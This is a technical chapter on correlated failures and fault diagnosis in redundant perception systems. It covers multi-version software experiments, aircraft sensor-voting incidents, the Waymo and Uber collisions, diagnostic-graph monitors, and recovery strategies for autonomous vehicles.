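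*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification. The program examines simulated radar echoes, tests 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

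Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The table compares the joint failures with what would be expected if the programs failed independently, calculated from the published failure counts.

| Joint failure | Expected per million inputs if independent | Observed per million inputs |
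|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 programs | 127 | 1,255 |
| At least three of the 27 programs | Less than 1 | 704 |
| Both programs in an average pair | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two programs in an average group of three | 1.1 | 37 |

The observed count of 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations above the expected count, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Some pairs of versions failed on nearly the same set of inputs. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them.

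A vote among three programs would still have reduced failures about 19-fold from the average program's 702 per million inputs, compared with more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. One bad program accounted for half of all the failures, and leaving it out roughly halves the 19-fold improvement. However, the researchers recorded a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing their results would expose that.

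### Why separate work produced the same mistakes

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs on which the second failed.

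Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. This mistake caused at least 71 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

Testing may also have raised the proportion of mistakes that were shared. Compilers and tests are good at catching individual slips, such as a wrong variable name, but they can miss a misunderstanding of geometry. About half of the 45 remaining faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

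The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. The researchers didn't claim that the same overlap would occur in other software. But the reasons they suggest apply to perception too. A half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for any detector, and developers are more likely to find and fix mistakes on common scenes than on rare ones. Networks trained on the same images may have more in common than the students' programs did.

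Independence is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million encounters. A test fleet that meets 10,000 obstacles a day would see one joint miss every 27 years on average.

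### Measuring the overlap between perception models

Perception models make far more errors than those programs, so their joint errors are easier to count. If A and B are wrong on shares p_A and p_B of inputs, and both are wrong on a share p_AB, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models err on exactly the same inputs. For the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested on nuScenes, the joint miss rate of 31.2% implies a correlation of at least 0.38. Across the two detectors, about two-thirds of misses were on objects that the other also missed. As in the earlier pedestrian example, distance may explain part of this overlap.

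When errors are rare, even a small correlation between them makes joint failures much more common. If two detectors each err on one input in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.02, both are wrong 21 times as often as they would be if the errors were independent.

Studies of vision models often report accuracy and agreement instead of joint errors, but those two figures give a lower bound on the joint error rate. Two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is. If they agree on a share g of inputs and the less accurate model is right on a share a, they must give the same wrong answer on at least a share g − a. For example, two models with 70% accuracy that agree on 90% of images make the same mistake on at least 20% of all images.

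This is why high agreement was a bad sign for some of the CLIP versions described earlier, whose accuracy had fallen on corrupted images. Training each version separately didn't make their errors independent, because they all started from the same network.

### Can fog, rain or snow defeat several sensors?

Fog degrades cameras and lidar together because its droplets scatter the light that both depend on. In a simple model where fog scatters a fraction β of the light per metre, the contrast of an object at distance R falls to e^(−βR) of its clear-weather value. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo falls to e^(−2βR). In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, β is about 0.03. An object 50 metres away then keeps 22% of its contrast in the camera image and returns 5% of its usual lidar echo.

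Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog affects it much less. Adding radar therefore helps in fog, provided that the fusion model uses it. Wet snow, however, can cover all three sensors at once.

Separate miss rates for each sensor don't show how often the sensors fail together. Suppose the camera misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and the lidar misses 30%. The share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It would be 12% if the misses were independent, but there is little reason to expect independence when the same fog affects both sensors. To find the joint rate, researchers have to run both sensors on the same scenes and record which of them missed each pedestrian.

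The driving simulations by Tian and colleagues treated raindrops on the camera lens and rain or snow on the lidar as separate faults, so the results don't show what would happen if one storm affected both sensors.

### Flight 888T

Aircraft often carry three copies of an important sensor so that two working copies can outvote a faulty one. An angle-of-attack sensor uses a small vane that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

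On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the French investigation, which found that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise.

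*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the official findings that the two sensors stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees within about two minutes of each other. Both readings were normal for cruising flight. They agreed because both sensors had been working when they froze. The monitoring system gave no warning.

The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate its automatic protection against stalling. The protection never activated, because it relied on the two frozen sensors. The third sensor still worked and set off a separate stall warning, but the crew lost control during the recovery. The crew also contributed to the loss of control by improvising the test far below the 14,000 feet in Airbus's manual and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, leaving the tail trimmed fully nose-up.

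In a similar incident in 2014, a vote among three sensors on an Airbus A321 rejected the only one that was working. The other two had frozen at about 4.5 degrees soon after takeoff from Bilbao. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's air accident investigators, explains that the flight computers compare each reading with the average of all three and reject any sensor that differs too much. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the frozen sensors are 1 degree from the average and the working one is 2 degrees away. Whenever two sensors give the same wrong reading, the correct reading is twice as far from the average as theirs.

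This time the protection activated when it should not have. Its limit falls as the aircraft flies faster, and the limit had dropped below the frozen readings. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute before the crew recovered. A fault message identified the third sensor, and the crew turned off the unit that processed its data, but this made no difference. They regained normal handling only after turning off one of the units connected to a frozen sensor, and then landed safely.

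Other comparisons could have exposed the frozen sensors. On flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel used from the takeoff weight. The gap between the two estimates triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice the message. The A321's reading stayed the same for about an hour and a half, which a check over time could have flagged as suspicious.

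Adding more sensors of the same kind does not necessarily prevent them from failing together. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, warned that oil left over from manufacturing could thicken in the cold and affect several angle-of-attack sensors at once. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), a safety directive, reports that all of these sensors on an Airbus A330 became blocked during a climb, so voting among them could not have recovered the correct angle.

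### Two cars and one towed pickup

Using more cars doesn't provide independent checks if they all run the same software. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, made because its orientation didn't match the tow truck's. Waymo doesn't describe a missed detection or a conflict between sensors. A camera and a lidar could therefore have agreed on the pickup's exact position without preventing either collision.

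Comparing predicted and observed positions over time might have been more useful, because the pickup stayed at the same odd angle as it moved. Suppose a system expects a vehicle to travel forwards at 10 metres per second, but a tow truck is pulling it backwards at that speed. After half a second, the vehicle is 10 metres from its predicted position. Waymo doesn't say exactly what its cars predicted, so we can't tell whether this check would have detected the error in time.

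The second collision shows why one car's performance is poor evidence about whether an identical car will make the same mistake. Even if such a failure is very rare across all driving, it becomes much more likely when another car with the same software meets the same situation. If the two cars had shared their predictions, they might have agreed on the wrong one.

Identical software makes it easier to correct a known fault in every vehicle. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished updating its fleet on 12 January 2024. The recall covered up to 444 vehicles, according to the news report *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck*.

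## When outputs disagree, can the system tell which is wrong?

Suppose a camera detector reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and a lidar detector reports an empty road. If both sensors have a clear view, one of the outputs must be wrong. But the conflict looks the same whether the camera detector reported a pedestrian who wasn't there or the lidar detector missed a real one. The comparison is therefore enough for fault detection (deciding that something in the system is wrong) but not for fault identification (deciding which sensor, module or output is wrong).

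Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give several reasons for identifying faults as well as detecting them. Some faults matter more than others. For example, misjudging the position of a car on the far side of a divided motorway is less dangerous than missing a pedestrian ahead. Developers need to know which module to improve, and investigators need to trace the cause of an accident.

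The simplest way to decide which output is wrong is to choose in advance which one to trust. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, 2020) compares a camera detector's bounding boxes with a reference, which could come from another sensor or another vehicle. The method treats the reference as correct, so every mismatch counts as an error by the camera detector. Hu acknowledges that a wrong reference leads to a wrong diagnosis.

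Some faults are visible in a single output. Hu's method also measures how much the data changes between frames and how much it varies across the image. If nothing changes, the data has probably frozen, and if the image has no variation at all, the data is probably missing. With these tests, the system can trace a fault directly to the camera, but it can't detect that the network has missed a pedestrian in a sharp, moving image.

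### When does a majority find the fault?

When two outputs disagree, a third can show which is wrong without a trusted reference, as long as only one of the three is wrong. If two make the same mistake, a majority vote rejects the correct output, as happened with the flight computers on the Airbus A321.

Suppose detectors A, B and C each decide whether an obstacle is present, and each errs independently on 5% of inputs. They disagree on about 14% of inputs, and the majority is right in 95% of those cases. Now suppose A and B both use the camera and are wrong together on 3% of inputs instead of 0.25%, although each still errs on 5% overall and C's errors remain independent of theirs. The majority is then right in 73% of disagreements. When C, a lidar detector, disagrees with both camera detectors, it is right 38% of the time, compared with 5% when all the errors were independent.

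Three detectors with yes-or-no outputs always produce a majority, but three sensors measuring a distance may all disagree. If they place an obstacle at 20, 30 and 45 metres, at least two are badly wrong, and majority voting can't identify which.

The third output may also depend on one of the others. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) simulated a car with a GPS position, a motion sensor and a fused position. They fed the car false GPS data for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time, which also corrupted the fused position, so two of the three outputs were wrong. Their monitor detected a fault in every test, but it never identified the two faulty outputs when it used data from only a single moment. When it also compared each output with its previous value, it identified both in 46% of cases.

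### Diagnostic graphs

Voting works for outputs that estimate the same thing, but a perception system can run many other tests. A test can compare two sensors, check an output against its earlier value or examine one output alone. A diagnostic graph combines the results of these tests. It lists every possible fault and links each test to the faults that could make it fail.

After running the tests, the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failures. If f_i is 1 when fault i is present and 0 when it is absent, the monitor minimises

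f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

while making sure that every failed test involves at least one fault that is present. The graph can also include known dependencies, such as the rule that a faulty output implies a fault in the module that produced it.

Suppose the camera conflicts with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. A camera fault alone explains both failed tests. Faults in both the lidar and the radar would also explain them, but the monitor selects the camera because that explanation requires only one fault. A majority vote would give the same answer.

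The graph can also help when there are only two sensors. If the camera and lidar disagree, either could be at fault. But if another test finds that the camera image has frozen, a camera fault explains both results, while a lidar fault explains only the disagreement.

Choosing the smallest set of faults that explains the disagreement assumes that one fault is more likely than several. This is reasonable when faults are rare and independent, but it can be wrong when fog or a faulty shared clock affects several outputs at once.

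### How many faults can the system locate?

A system's diagnosability is the largest number k for which the test results always identify every fault, provided that no more than k are present. For tests that each compare two items, with N possible faults,

k ≤ (N − 1)/2

If two of four outputs contain the same error, they agree with each other and conflict with the two correct outputs, which also agree with each other. The checks would give the same results if the correct and faulty pairs were swapped, so the system can't tell which pair is wrong. A fifth output, if correct, would break the tie. The system can therefore locate at most one faulty output among three or four, and at most two among five.

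A system with too few tests can fall short of this limit. Each possible fault must be involved in at least k tests, and the tests must also connect the outputs well enough. The theory comes from 1960s research on computers with several processors. An earlier version of *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts an example with five processors in a ring, each testing only the next.

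Suppose five processors are arranged in a ring and each tests the next. Processor 5 reports a fault in processor 1, processor 2 reports a fault in processor 3, and the other tests pass. The faulty processors could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, in which case processor 2's report is unreliable. The ring can therefore locate only one fault, although five processors could locate two with enough tests.

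Comparing successive moments adds tests, which can raise the number of faults a system can locate. In the 2021 study, comparing four object-detection outputs at one moment could locate one fault, and adding the previous moment raised the limit to two. However, a camera fault that lasts through both moments counts as two faults and reaches that limit.

### Finding the most likely faults

Real tests sometimes miss faults or raise false alarms. The probabilistic version of the diagnostic graph therefore gives each test a probability p_d of detecting a fault that is present and a probability p_a of raising a false alarm for one that is absent. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − p_d) for every fault present and (1 − p_a) for every fault absent. The monitor estimates these probabilities and the frequency of each fault from training examples, then selects the most likely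 set of faults given all the test results.

Suppose a camera-lidar test has p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.01 for each sensor, and the test fails. The table shows how the most likely explanation depends on how often each sensor is normally wrong.

| Explanation of the failed test | Camera wrong on 10% of inputs, lidar on 2% | Each wrong on 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 14% | 42% |
| Only the camera is wrong | 71% | 29% |
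| Only the lidar is wrong | 13% | 29% |
| Both are wrong | 2% | Less than 1% |

In the middle column, the monitor can select the camera as the faulty sensor even with only two sensors, because the camera is wrong more often. This is a more flexible form of trusting one sensor over another, and it has the same weakness, since error rates learned in clear weather will still favour the lidar when snow covers it.

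Antonante and colleagues also define a probabilistic form of diagnosability. It limits the average number of mistakes, counting both missed faults and false ones, instead of guaranteeing that there are none:

average in use ≤ average in testing + N × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of test samples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 16 possible faults, 165 samples and δ = 5%, the last term adds 1.7 mistakes per sample. The bound assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as later use, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift.

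### The Apollo experiment

The researchers tested these methods on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Apollo has a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and a fusion module. Each of the four outputs could have three faults: a missed or false object, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class. Each module could also have one fault, which makes 16 possible faults. The researchers used 18 tests, three for each of the six pairs of outputs, to compare the number of objects, their positions and their classes.

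The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and two turkeys walking into the road. They produced 1,650 samples, with 1,320 used for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a possible fault was present.

| Method | All 16 faults | 12 output faults | 4 module faults |
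|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely set of faults | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| Flag the less trusted output | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Flag every fault linked to a failed test | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% |

The best method's overall accuracy is 93.30%, or about one wrong decision per sample, since each sample requires 16 decisions. The paper's text gives the overall accuracy as 96.72%, but its table gives that figure for output faults only.

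Accuracy also makes the task look easier than it is, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. For output faults, a monitor that never reported anything would have been right in 92.6% of decisions. The best method had a precision of 85% (the share of reported faults that were real) and a recall of 67% (the share of real faults that it reported). The published percentages imply that the test samples contained 146 output faults, and that the method found 98, missed 48 and reported 17 that did not exist.

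The best method was less than one percentage point ahead of a rule that flagged the less trusted output in each failed test. The researchers ranked radar as the most reliable, followed by fusion, lidar and the camera. Much of the best method's success may therefore have come from learning which sensors usually failed in these scenarios. The test samples may also have closely resembled the training samples, because the researchers ran the tests every 0.3 seconds in the same ten scenarios.

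### Why a simple rule detected faults better

A rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right about whether a fault was present 89.09% of the time, compared with 76.67% for the most-likely-set method. Antonante and colleagues explain that this probabilistic method sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm.

The last column of the earlier probability table shows how this can happen. A false alarm is the most likely single explanation, at 42%, so the method reports no fault. But the other explanations total 58%, so a fault is more likely than not. To decide whether to raise an alarm, a monitor should add the probabilities of the explanations that involve a fault.

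The size of the gap also depends on which reports are scored. The method scored 88.48% on its reports about outputs and 64.85% on its reports about modules, and the 76.67% is the average of the two. On outputs alone, the method did worse than the simple rule on only one of the 165 samples.

A system can prevent a collision by detecting that outputs disagree, even if it can't tell which one is wrong. In the 2021 study, an overturned truck blocked the car's lane in 20 simulated runs, and in 14 Apollo failed to detect it and crashed. The monitor raised its most serious alarms an average of about four seconds before impact, and the researchers concluded that stopping the car at these alarms would have prevented nearly all the collisions.

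### What does a passed test prove?

The number of faults that the Apollo monitor could locate with certainty depended on how far its developers could trust the tests.

| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always locate |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever any linked fault is present | 5 |
| It may also pass when all its linked faults are present | 3 |
| It may pass whatever faults are present | 0 |

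The middle assumption allows for two detectors missing the same pedestrian. Under this assumption, the formula would allow up to seven of 16 possible faults to be located, but the actual tests support only three. Under the last assumption, a fault might not make any test fail, so a faulty system could produce the same results as a working one.

Even the middle assumption is too optimistic for the position test. Suppose the camera places a car 3 metres too far away, which counts as a fault, and the lidar places it 1 metre too far away, which doesn't. The two positions differ by only 2 metres, so the test passes even though exactly one output is faulty. The test can also fail when neither output is faulty. If one sensor places the car 2 metres too near and the other places it 2 metres too far, the positions differ by 4 metres. All three assumptions rule out such false alarms.

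The guarantees therefore describe an idealised set of tests, not Apollo's real performance. The smallest-set method in the experiment did not use passed tests, so it was not guaranteed to locate even one fault, yet its overall accuracy was 91.06%.

### The deer

In one scenario that Antonante and colleagues kept out of the training and test samples, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. At first, the radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed. The monitor correctly identified the camera's miss 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

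The deer then moved out of the radar's coverage and into the lidar's. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped, although the deer was still ahead. The alarm resumed when the deer re-entered the radar's coverage.

The researchers suggest a test that stores the radar's earlier detection, since an animal that leaves a sensor's view is probably still nearby. Without that record, a car that started driving again as soon as the alarm stopped could still hit the deer.

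The correct identification should also be treated with some caution, because the deer was outside the lidar's coverage when the first alarm sounded and only the camera and radar provided separate evidence. A false radar echo could have produced similar test results, and the monitor might then have wrongly flagged the camera. In ten runs with different lighting and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision. There were no false alarms, but every run contained a real deer.

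A robot with too few sensors to identify a fault can sometimes gather more evidence by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts how each possible fault would affect a set of tests after different movements. The robot then favours movements that make those predictions easy to tell apart without taking it too far from its planned path. For example, a camera may find few distinctive points because its lens is damaged or because it faces a blank surface. If it finds more points when the robot turns towards a rougher surface, the lens is probably fine. The researchers demonstrated the method in a scenario with a space robot exploring an asteroid, which has much more freedom to turn and look than a car in traffic. They also assumed that only one fault occurs at a time.

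### Tests on real vehicles

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone left tests on real-world data to future work. Some later studies used nuPlan, a dataset of real driving, but mainly addressed how dangerous a perception failure is. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) estimates this danger, and *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines a similar assessment with plans for recovery.

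In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024) tested fault identification on automated shuttle buses. A sensor failure they caused also triggered errors in the localisation and perception modules, which rely on sensor data. Their system used a graph of these dependencies to trace the errors back to the sensors and hide those in the other modules. It briefly and wrongly showed a localisation error too, because the localisation test reacted faster than the sensor test.

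Most of the tests in this demonstration measured whether messages arrived on time. They could identify a lidar that had stopped sending data, but not one that sent every scan on time while its detector missed a pedestrian. One test compared message content to check the bus's estimated position.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, compared the camera and lidar detections themselves on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They attached a poster of a car to a box and drove towards it. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model detected no vehicle. The monitor flagged the conflict when the poster entered a safety zone around the ID.3, which then made an emergency stop.

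The design requires a majority of models to confirm each object in that zone. The car had only two models, so the monitor could detect the conflict but not identify the faulty output. A third model might not have resolved the conflict correctly, because a second camera model could also have mistaken the poster for a vehicle. Rejecting the camera's output completely would also have been risky, since the box was a real obstacle. The test was a single staged demonstration, and Aslam and colleagues plan to measure the system's performance on public roads.

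## What should a system do when its outputs disagree?

Even a good check raises mostly false alarms when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous perception error, and a check flags 95% of those frames and 1% of all others. In a million frames, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. At ten frames a second, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour and three or four real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, far below the 5% used for many of the checks described so far.

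### Filtering the alarms

A system can reduce false alarms by waiting until several frames in a row fail the check, but this helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because whatever causes one, such as a half-hidden cyclist, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million frames, or about once every 28 hours. If each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the check still produces about 45 false alarms an hour that last three frames or more.

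Waiting also takes time. The third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time. Waiting for the tenth frame takes 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 18 metres. The rule can miss real errors too. If the check flags each dangerous frame 95% of the time, independently of the others, it flags three in a row only 86% of the time.

The system can also ignore conflicts that don't affect where the car is going. Antonante and colleagues built a risk estimator that starts from a failure their monitor has detected, constructs a plausible alternative scene, and compares the risk of the car's planned movement in the original and alternative scenes. If the camera may have missed a van parked on a side street, but the plan is equally safe with or without the van, the estimated risk is low. On nuPlan, the estimator's F1 score, which combines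 precision and recall, was twice that of the best existing method. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a simpler approach, a lightweight monitor for speed and position errors large enough to be dangerous.

Judging relevance requires predicting where other road users will go, and the perception error may have made that prediction wrong. A filter that excludes a pedestrian until she steps into the car's lane may leave too little time to brake.

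### When is a response worth its cost?

Detecting an error is only half of fault tolerance, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains, and the other half is recovery. A response is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, M is the harm that responding to a real error prevents, and F is the cost of responding to a false alarm. In the opening example p is 0.94%, so M must be more than 105 times F. Emergency braking in dense traffic might not pass this test, because the driver behind may be unable to stop. Easing off the accelerator almost certainly would. The system can therefore start with a cheap response and move to a more expensive one as the evidence grows.

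The least disruptive response is often to keep both possibilities open while making sure the car could handle the worse one. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when its camera detector reports an obstacle 60 metres ahead and its lidar detector reports a clear road. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 37.5 metres. The car can therefore continue for 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and collect 15 more frames before it must brake.

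*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) applied the same principle to people working near robot arms in a simulated factory. A radio system located each worker by a tag, and a camera-based detector located them separately. If the two positions stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second, the robots worked normally. If not, the controller took the last position on which the sensors had agreed and calculated how far the worker could have walked since then. It stopped any robot whose virtual fence the worker might have crossed.

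This caution restricts the robot more the longer the sensors disagree. If a worker was last seen 5 metres from the fence and can move at 2 metres per second, the robot has to stop after 2.5 seconds. The starting position may also be slightly wrong. From 1,000 calibration samples, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded with at least 95% probability that positions the sensors agreed on were within 0.8 metres of the true position. To allow for that error, the robot has to stop after 2.1 seconds instead.

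The 5-centimetre limit could also cause many unnecessary stops. The camera took a picture every 0.2 seconds, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in that time. Unless the system estimates positions between pictures, two correct sensors could fail the test. The researchers did not report how often the robots stopped.

### Reducing the weight of an unreliable source

A system that needs a single estimate can give less weight to sources that are probably wrong. The camera-radar design described earlier would do this, but its developers did not build it. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, tested the idea on different versions of the same image. One network predicts depth from the original photograph, and seven others predict it from altered versions, such as an edge map or a greyscale or blurred copy. Each network estimates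 its uncertainty σ at every pixel, and the system weights each prediction by 1/σ².

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a wall as 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0 metres, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 metre. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives weights of 100, 25 and 1, so the combined estimate is 3.06 metres, whereas a plain average would be 3.73. But if the third network wrongly reported an uncertainty of 0.1 metres, the combined estimate would be 3.91, which is worse than the plain average.

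Networks are often this overconfident on unfamiliar images, so Yeo and colleagues trained theirs further on noisy and blurred images to make the estimated uncertainty rise with the error. When they tested the networks on 11 other kinds of distortion, the combined predictions were more accurate than those of a single network or an ordinary ensemble.

The method also helped against attacks, without any training on attacked images. Under the strongest attack tested, its depth error was 31% lower than a single network's, while an ordinary ensemble's was 7% higher. For surface normals, the improvement was 11%. A network trained on such attacks had less than half the method's depth error. The attacks used at most 20 steps, so a stronger search might have reduced the benefit.

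Giving each network a different version of the image helped even when their outputs were averaged without weights. On distorted ImageNet photographs, a plain average of eight networks scored 67.9 on a standard error measure, compared with 70.4 for an ordinary ensemble and 76.2 for a single network. All eight still depend on one camera, so none can recover an object hidden by a leaf on the lens.

### Switching to a backup

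A system should stop using a source that has failed completely, but many fusion networks can't. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares camera-lidar detectors on nuScenes after removing some or all of one sensor's data. The table shows mean average precision for two existing detectors and the paper's own, MoME.

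| Detector | Both sensors working | Lidar missing | Lidar covers only the front 120° | Cameras missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 59.7 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored 34.9. SparseFusion had the same kind of camera data when its lidar failed, but it detected nothing because it had never learned to work without lidar.

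MoME has three decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into boxes. One uses the camera, one uses lidar and one uses both. For each candidate object, a small router selects a decoder based on the features around the object's position. If the lidar stops working behind the car, MoME can use the camera alone there and both sensors in front. The router adds about 4 milliseconds to the 270 that CMT takes.

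Choosing by confidence works much worse. When Park and colleagues ran all three decoders and selected outputs by confidence score, precision with both sensors working fell to 33.4. The decoders' scores were not on a common scale, so a poor box from one could score higher than a good box from another.

Most of MoME's advantage over SparseFusion probably comes from training with missing sensors, since CMT also trained that way and scored 38.3 without lidar. MoME's router trained only on complete sensor failures. When the lidar was missing, it sent 92% of candidates to the camera decoder, but it sent 99% to the decoder that uses both sensors in fog and 95% in snow. MoME was still more accurate than CMT, by 1.6 points in fog and 0.9 in snow, but it rarely switched away from using both sensors. The experiment therefore supports switching away from a sensor that has failed completely more than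 from one that fog has degraded.

### Can adaptation make the outputs agree on an error?

When a network works badly in new conditions, a system can adjust it during use instead of replacing it, which is called test-time adaptation. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rapid Network Adaptation* on tasks that included depth estimation. For depth, they matched points across several images to calculate distances for less than 0.2% of the pixels. A small controller network compares these distances with the main network's depth map and adjusts that network's features.

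The adjustment reduced depth error by 46% on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scans, and by 30% on distorted images from Replica, another indoor dataset. It took about 0.01 seconds, while the usual method of retraining on each batch took 3 to 5 seconds for a similar result. Some of the gain came from access to measured distances. On the Replica images, a network that received only those distances, without the photograph, reduced the error by 31%.

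Adaptation is much riskier when its only goal is agreement. Suppose a wall is 20 metres away and two outputs place it at 20 and 30 metres, an average error of 5 metres. The system can remove the conflict by moving both outputs to 25, which leaves the average error at 5 metres, or by moving both to 30, which doubles it.

Yeo and colleagues observed a similar failure with real networks. They adapted a depth network to out-of-focus images in three ways: by reducing its uncertainty, by matching its predicted edges to those in the image, and by fitting its predictions to measured distances. Each method achieved its immediate goal, but only fitting to the distances reduced the true error. On ScanNet, reducing the uncertainty increased the depth error by 22%.

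When noise had ruined the depth maps of a sequence of images, making the maps consistent with one another helped only after the researchers had corrected them with measured distances.

Optimising for agreement can hide an error and remove the evidence that would reveal it. After a system has adjusted its depth map to fit its surface normals, a match between them is little evidence that either is right. A safer design would adapt to one source, such as lidar distances, and check the result with a comparison that played no part in the adaptation.

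### Slowing, stopping and the Uber crash

If none of these measures resolves a serious conflict, a car has to slow down or stop. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, produced more than five seconds of conflicting outputs about a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. It hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

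| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
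| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's previous positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object. Those positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

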